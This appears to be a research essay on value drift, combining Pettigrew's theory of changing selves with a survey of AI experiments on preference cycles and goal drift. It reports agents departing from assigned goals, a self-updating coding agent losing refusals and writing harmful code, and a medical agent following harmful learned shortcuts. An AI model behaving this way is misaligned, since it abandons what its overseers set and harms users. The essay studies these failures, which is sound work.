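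People usually continue to prefer more money to less. A reader of Grace's argument imagined someone choosing between five lovely plates, the same five with ten ugly ones added, and five plates of ordinary quality. She prefers the larger set to the five lovely plates because it contains more, the ordinary plates to the larger set because their average quality is higher, and the lovely plates to the ordinary ones because they are better quality. If she paid 25 cents for each swap, the reader expects that she would soon notice she was worse off than three swaps earlier, with the same plates and 75 cents less, and stop.

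### Three standards for the pills

When an agent's preferences change over time, they can be coherent at each moment and still conflict with one another. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of a man whose friend has spare tickets to two musicals. In the morning he pays a little for *Hamilton*, though he could have *In the Heights* for free. In the afternoon he changes his mind and pays a little more to switch. He ends up with a ticket he could have had for nothing, so both his morning and afternoon selves have lost money.

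Pettigrew, a philosopher, denies that this makes the chooser's preferences irrational. The chooser could have avoided the fees by preferring *In the Heights* all day. But if his friend had offered a choice only in the morning, that preference would have led him to the wrong show by the standards of his actual morning self. No fixed preference does better in every situation by the standards of both selves, and there is no third standard to judge them by.

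Gandhi doesn't even pay a fee, so the verdict on his chain depends entirely on the standard.

One candidate is the values of the first version, V₀. Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman, retold by Pettigrew, supports it. A young socialist count arranges to give his future estates to the peasants and makes his wife promise not to cancel the arrangement, even if he later asks her to. He grows conservative and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because in an ethically important sense the older man isn't the person she made the promise to. But this standard could bind people for life to whatever they once wanted. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, complains of the "dead hand of the past" when he discusses resolute choice. V₀ is also first only because we start the chain there, and it presumably acquired its own values through earlier changes.

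The ordinary rule in decision theory is to use the present version's values, but the rule's verdict on the chain changes as the agent does. V₁₀₀'s approval is also weak evidence that the chain went well. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to covertly manipulate a man into adopting a child. The man comes to love the child and is glad when he learns what the government did. Some defenders of such interventions would count his later approval as support for them, but Pettigrew explains elsewhere that the approval exists only because the intervention changed the man's values. Likewise, the pills produced V₁₀₀'s approval of them.

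Pettigrew's own answer is to weigh all the selves. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding on behalf of the group. If the result of option a is certain, its value is

α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₙUₙ(a),

where U₁ to Uₙ are the utility functions the agent would have at different times if it chose a, and the weights α₁ to αₙ add up to 1. If the result is uncertain, the agent averages over the possibilities using its present beliefs.

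If V₀ refuses every pill, it remains V₀ and values the result at 0, whatever the weights. If it takes them all, the 101 versions value the end at between −900 and +100, with an average of −235 under equal weights. Another method would have every version judge both outcomes and then average their judgments. The table compares both a short and a long chain with never starting, using each standard. Values are in millions of dollars.

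| Standard | After 5 pills | After 100 pills |
|---|---|---|
| First version | +2.5 | −900 |
| Last version | +7.5 | +1,100 |
| Every version judges both outcomes, equal weights | +5 | +100 |
| Pettigrew's rule, equal weights | +4.1 | −235 |

The short chain is acceptable by all four standards, but the long chain is acceptable by only some. When every version judges both outcomes, the early versions' objections to the end exactly cancel the late versions' objections to the beginning, leaving only the $100 million. Pettigrew's rule gives a different result because it leaves out the late versions' objections to the beginning. V₁₀₀ would hate to be V₀ again, which accounts for 1,000 of its 1,100, but V₁₀₀ will never exist if V₀ refuses the pills.

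Pettigrew defends this feature with a choice between two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and then you eat the ice cream. You should clearly take the first menu, even though you will then wish you had the ice cream. For the same reason, he rejects the argument that you should do something because you'll be glad you did it.

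The result still depends on how long each version lasts. If V₁₀₀ lived on for another 238 rounds, and each round counted as much as one version in the chain, Pettigrew's rule would favour taking the pills. The rule also compares V₁₀₀'s satisfaction with its outcome to V₀'s satisfaction with a different outcome, so it needs a common scale with a common zero, which the pill model has only by assumption.

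### How much should a later self count?

Giving past, present and future selves equal weight makes it too easy to adopt whatever values the world will satisfy. In Pettigrew's example, Aneri is choosing between police work and conservation. Her past and present selves value the police job at 2 and the conservation job at 6. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her future self will value that job at 18. If she chooses conservation, its value stays at 6. With equal weights, the police job averages about 7.3 and ranks above conservation. It ranks below conservation if her future self as a police officer gets less than a quarter of the total weight.

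In the same way, someone living under an oppressive government might do better by learning to approve of it than by resisting. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. In the extreme case, an agent gives all the weight to its future self, so it has the same reason as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent to adopt a utility function that is always satisfied.

He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to those of the present self. A distant self can't determine the decision merely by caring more intensely, because its weight shrinks as its values become more extreme. Past selves may deserve some weight too. In a short post, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew says we may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for us, and to future selves because our decisions affect them. He leaves the exact weights open.

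For V₀, closeness is a good safeguard against planning to become V₁₀₀, but it doesn't stop the drift, because each new version measures closeness from itself. Suppose each version gives half the weight to itself and half to the version one pill later. The present version values the next pill at 0.9. Its successor, who will have the money and no regrets about the change, values it at 1. The average is 0.95, so giving weight to its successor makes the pill slightly more attractive to the agent. Pettigrew accepts that shifting weights will change an agent's preferences and leave it open to exploitation, since he doesn't think exploitability shows irrationality. Someone who wants to limit value drift has to fix the weights in advance and explain why later versions should respect them.

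### Drift or growth?

The first version may want its values to change. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less, so he considers spending more time with a friend who is better at enjoying herself. Armstrong 1 similarly wants to care more about other people. These are second-order preferences, or preferences about what to prefer. They can justify a first step, but Pettigrew doubts that they can settle the matter, because they often change along with ordinary preferences. He also sees no reason to give them priority when the two conflict.

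Some changes of value might instead be discoveries. Pettigrew considers the view, which he doesn't share, that what we value reflects our beliefs about what is objectively valuable. A new parent who says that holding the baby taught her the importance of family may mean this literally. If so, a rule about beliefs called the Reflection Principle could help identify learning. It requires your present confidence in a claim to equal the probability-weighted average of the levels of confidence you might have later. For example, if you know that tomorrow's evidence will persuade you of a claim, you should already believe it.

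Effie, who is twenty, values a career in the army at 5. She expects that by thirty she will value it at either 8.2 or 1.8, with equal probability. These average 5, so the change she expects is consistent with learning. Gandhi, by contrast, knows in advance in which direction each pill will shift his preferences. If he thought he would learn a truth about killing by taking the pills, he should already be less opposed to it. He isn't, so by his own standard he is not learning anything from them.

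The advantage of this test is that an agent can apply it before it changes, but the test can't identify growth by itself. Pettigrew points out that someone who has just taken magic mushrooms may know he will soon be confident that he is floating in space, but he shouldn't believe it now. The principle therefore applies only to changes the agent expects to be rational, and even then it may fail. If the evidence about a stock-market crash permits any confidence between 44% and 47%, a person could knowingly move from 45% to 46% without having learned anything or made a mistake. Values might move between reasonable positions in the same way, which would be neither growth nor corruption.

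The principle also can't be used to decide who is right when an agent expects to change and doesn't already agree with its later self. A racist may predict that living abroad would make him less racist and regard this as a reason to stay home. He doesn't see the change as learning, but he may be wrong about that.

One test is whether the later version could give the earlier one reasons that don't depend on already sharing its new values. The traveller has such reasons if he can describe people he has met and beliefs that turned out to be false. V₁₀₀ has none to offer V₀, who knew all along what the pills did and how much they paid. Armstrong's chain is harder to judge because each step comes with an argument. The earlier version can check the argument for flaws before changing, which would probably have stopped Armstrong 5, whose plan to value everything worthwhile was circular. This check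 is fallible, since a committed racist may reject good reasons and a clever successor may persuade its predecessor with bad ones.

These questions don't arise for a naive agent, because it expects to keep its present values. In Pettigrew's formula, it would enter the same utility function for every future self, so the weights wouldn't affect the average. A naive V₀ therefore values the first pill at 0.9 and its plan to take five at 2.5, even if it intends to weigh its successors' values fairly. It also passes the Reflection Principle's test automatically, because the values it expects to have are the ones it has now. It would have to learn that V₅ will want a sixth pill before any of these methods could give it a different answer.

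## What has been measured in AI systems?

Most of the relevant experiments use language models, because researchers can ask them thousands of questions and restart them from the same state. Researchers have studied the structure of these models' preferences in detail, and have tracked how their goals and behaviour change during long tasks or after updates. They have done much less research on models' predictions of their own later choices, which distinguish a naive agent from a sophisticated one.

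### How often preferences form cycles

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models choose which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. The researchers usually asked each question ten times in each order, then fitted a utility function that gave every outcome an average value and a spread. The spread allowed for a model sometimes choosing the outcome it generally ranked lower.

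Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1% of the sets sampled. The utility function also predicted larger models' choices better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of its other choices on average.

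A low rate of cycles doesn't rule out a money pump. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million sets of three, so a rate of one in a thousand would leave about 20,000 cycles, and a dealer needs only one to exploit the model. But cycles are probably most common among outcomes that the model values almost equally, so it would pay little to swap one for another.

The low rate also depends on averaging. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They used seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave twelve sets of choices per model. In 60% of the sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer on every pair. Random answers would do this in about one set in 400. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability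 on every pair in only 13% of the sets.

Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, but it matched none of the separate sets. The separate sets seem more relevant for predicting a money pump, because a dealer acts on the model's answer on one occasion and can choose which option to mention first. However, the experiment recorded each answer before the model could reason, and a model that reasons first may answer differently.

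Larger models aren't more coherent on every measure. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and found violations of transitivity only in versions trained to chat or follow instructions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used experiments designed to reveal human biases and found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

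### One ranking or several?

Preference cycles might come from random noise around a single ranking, or from several rankings that each make sense. Chawla, Thompson and Young argue for the second explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They had seven open-weight models compare jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

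Chawla and colleagues' statistical test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All seven models violated this condition, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the results, and that this rules out the statistical model Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

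That conclusion goes too far, because their test assumes equally noisy utilities for every outcome, while Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only C's utility varies much, with a standard deviation of 10. The agent will pick A over B almost every time but A over C only about 58% of the time. These choices violate the condition even though the agent has a single ranking and no cycle. The cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is stronger evidence, because unequal noise can't explain a full cycle in a model's usual choices.

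Several rankings often predicted the choices better than one. Predicting GPT-OSS 20B's choices about the car accidents took the equivalent of about four rankings. Predicting Gemma 4 31B's took only one, but that model also violated the condition, so a mixture of rankings can't fully explain the violations. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether models choose by drawing from several rankings, and only 22% of their sets fitted this pattern. After averaging, four of the five models fitted the pattern, so some of the apparent mixture may come from combining answers to different questions.

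If a model does draw a new ranking for each choice, a dealer could exploit it even if none of its rankings contains a cycle. Suppose the model is equally likely to rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. If it starts with A and the dealer offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, it will accept each offer with a probability of two thirds. A dealer who repeats refused offers can therefore bring it back to A in 4.5 offers on average, collecting a fee for each of the three swaps. This model is like the man who was a scholar, a merchant and a politician, except that its preferences change at random rather than with its way of life.

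### Would a model pay?

A list of choices can reveal cyclic preferences, but a money pump works only if the agent will also give something up to get what it prefers. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that Chadwick and colleagues (2025) found that money pumps could directly exploit language models' intransitive preferences. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that this must be true of any system that works by predicting the next word. Even if that is correct, the argument doesn't establish how often someone trading with a model would find a profitable cycle or how much the model would pay.

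Another possible money pump starts when an agent chooses one option but puts a higher price on the other. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes 25,920 queries to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In its opening example, a business can pursue an 80% chance of a $300 job or a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. A model recommends calling the first customer, but in a separate session sets a higher selling price for the second lead. The post treats the leads as equal in expected value, though the first is worth $240 and the second $280. The conflict remains, because it is hard to reconcile ranking a lead lower with pricing it higher.

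If the model would also buy at the prices it names, a dealer could sell it the risky lead, swap that for the safe one, and buy the safe one back for less. People often demand more to sell something than they would pay for it, and if models do the same, this money pump may fail. A model that sees all three trades in one conversation might also detect the loss, as Alex could after a few rounds with his computer.

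Stated preferences may not motivate a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the utilities it fitted and the models' behaviour. *Do LLMs have desires* explains why such a gap is difficult to test. The test requires tasks on which a model can do better by trying harder, but telling models to give their best effort didn't improve their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. It did improve some writing, including persuasive essays and grant abstracts, so the researchers used writing tasks. If a model's stated preferences form a cycle but it makes no effort to get the options it says it prefers, a dealer can't profit from the cycle.

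### Indifference or a preference gap?

The forced choices in these experiments hide incomplete preferences. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as a sign of completeness. When a model always picks the option labelled A, whichever outcome that is, they count it as indifferent. GPT-4o always picked A when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It consistently took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000.

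This pattern fits indifference and a preference gap equally well, since a large enough improvement to one option would also settle the choice in a case like Kay's. Testing GPT-4o with a small change would distinguish the two. If it is indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money at $3,100, but if it has a preference gap, it should still have no settled choice.

Giving models a way to decline doesn't solve the problem either. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they preferred the options equally or that their choice depended on something. When asked about their preferences directly, models gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Many rankings may therefore look complete only because researchers required an answer. But "depends" could mean either that a model's preferences have a gap or that it has a definite preference that turns on facts the question left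 out.

A model can also favour an option because of its label or position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing between investments were largely consistent about the economics, but often gave different weights to identical portfolios when their labels or positions differed. An outside observer could mistake this effect for indifference or for a gap in the model's preferences.

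Models are also poor at recognising gaps in preferences that someone describes to them. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), the stated preferences sometimes left two bundles unranked. In those cases, two models almost never answered that they couldn't decide, although they answered correctly when the preferences did rank the bundles. An assistant with this fault might book the course for Kay as if she had preferred it. The result doesn't establish whether the models' own preferences have gaps.

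### Keeping a goal during a long task

Some evidence suggests that models' preferences could change just because time passes. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and other sums after delays of one month to five years. Its choices implied a hyperbolic discount curve, the kind that leads Strotz's consumer to abandon his plans. However, they asked every question from the same starting date, so they didn't test whether the model would reverse a choice as a reward came closer.

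Researchers have studied reversals more directly by assigning an agent a goal and watching what it does. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, while news and emails encouraged the other goal. Their main drift score compares the share of its budget that an agent invests according to its assigned goal under this pressure with the share it invests that way without it. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

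Average scores over 20 runs ranged across the models from 0.51 to 0.93 with a brief instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a brief instruction to minimise emissions. A more emphatic instruction to follow only the assigned goal removed most of this drift.

A second experiment more closely resembles Hammond's example of the potential addict. The agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made investments that counted as drift in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of its old stocks. But the researchers assigned the agent its temporary goal, whereas the addict chooses his first dose.

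Arike and colleagues suspect the agents were copying patterns from their own earlier actions. When they replaced an agent's earlier replies with nonsense, more nonsense led to more drift. A long stretch of irrelevant text had much less effect, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. They consider the evidence only suggestive, since most correlations weren't statistically significant.

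In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. After a longer run with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

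The inherited drift came from the context, the text the model was working from, and not from a decision to adopt new values. In a chain of AI agents, each agent may therefore pick up its predecessor's habits from the records it inherits, even if it would have kept its goal when starting afresh.

In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. This counts as drift because the models departed from their current instructions, although they were still following their original ones.

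Neither team asked an agent beforehand whether it would keep to its goal, or offered it a way to bind itself. Their experiments therefore measure whether agents carry out a plan, but don't show whether the agents that fail are naive.

### Updates the agent didn't choose

Changes can last longer when an agent learns from its own work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that update their memory, tools, working procedures or weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed software bugs for three rounds and stored the strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the stored strategies in its context. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and the remaining quarter led to neither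 a refusal nor working harmful code.

Shao and colleagues also trained models on coding problems that the models had set for themselves. They measured safety every ten steps over 200 steps, and it declined gradually. This training changed the models' weights, so clearing the context wouldn't restore the original behaviour.

The researchers gave agents records in which certain actions had earned good feedback, then presented a new case. Some of these memories encouraged bad shortcuts. One medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and advised them to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed such shortcuts against the interests of users or others in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote most of the records themselves, so the result shows more about how agents respond to misleading memories than about how often they would create them.

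These experiments are closer to value drift than the investment fund is, because each update can influence the next. The later coding agent also did things that the first one would almost always have refused. But a fixed procedure produced the updates from the agent's latest work and feedback. The agent wasn't given the choice to accept or reject them, so the results don't show whether it would have endorsed each step.

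### Offering changes the agent could refuse

Mazeika and colleagues tested how models respond to changes in their values. They took pairs of outcomes, described a future in which the model's preference between them had reversed, and measured how highly the model rated that future. Larger models gave lower ratings to reversals of their stronger preferences. Each reversal was a single hypothetical change, however, like the pill that would have made Gandhi a murderer at once, which he refused. The results therefore don't show whether a model would also refuse a series of smaller changes.

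Such data could help test the pill model, which depends on small changes causing disproportionately small losses. But Mazeika and colleagues report only a correlation, which doesn't show whether an AI's dislike of a reversal grows faster than the size of the reversal.

Stroganov's models could accept or reject changes to their own system prompts, but they drafted those changes themselves, and the first version never judged the last. None of the experiments described here offers a model a series of changes with known effects on its values, records which ones it accepts, and then has the first version judge the result. One that did could work as follows:

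1. Measure how much a model will give up to follow some rule, and which task rewards it will work for.
2. Tell it that it will receive up to a hundred offers to weaken the rule slightly, each with a reward, and that refusing one ends the series. Ask where it will stop.
3. Offer it, at a small cost, a lock that prevents changes beyond a limit it chooses.
4. Make the offers one at a time and apply each accepted change before the next. Clear the conversation between offers, so that the model can't simply copy its earlier acceptances.
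5. Reload the first version and have it compare the start with the end, in both orders. Ask the saved later versions too.

If the rewards and losses resemble those in the pill model, the theory predicts a different pattern for each kind of chooser.

| Kind of choice | Predicted stopping point | Buys the lock? | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Its preferred limit | No | Every change |
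| Myopic | None, since it has no plan | No | Every change |
| Sophisticated | Where it will actually stop | Yes, if cheap enough | Changes up to its limit with the lock, none without it |
| Resolute | Its preferred limit | No | Changes up to its limit |

A model might accept every change out of a habit of agreeing, and its prediction might sound plausible but be unrelated to how it will choose. Two control groups would help. In one, the researchers would record accepted changes without applying them. If those models accepted just as many, changed values wouldn't explain the acceptances. In the other, the researchers would offer changes that strengthened the rule, to see whether models accept any edit that comes with a reward.

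It also matters whether the changes are made to the system prompt or to the weights. If the researchers edited only the prompt, the unchanged weights might keep pulling each version towards the original values. In the pill model, a strong enough pull stops the drift early. A model that resisted drift when only its prompt changed could therefore still drift if the accepted changes altered its weights.
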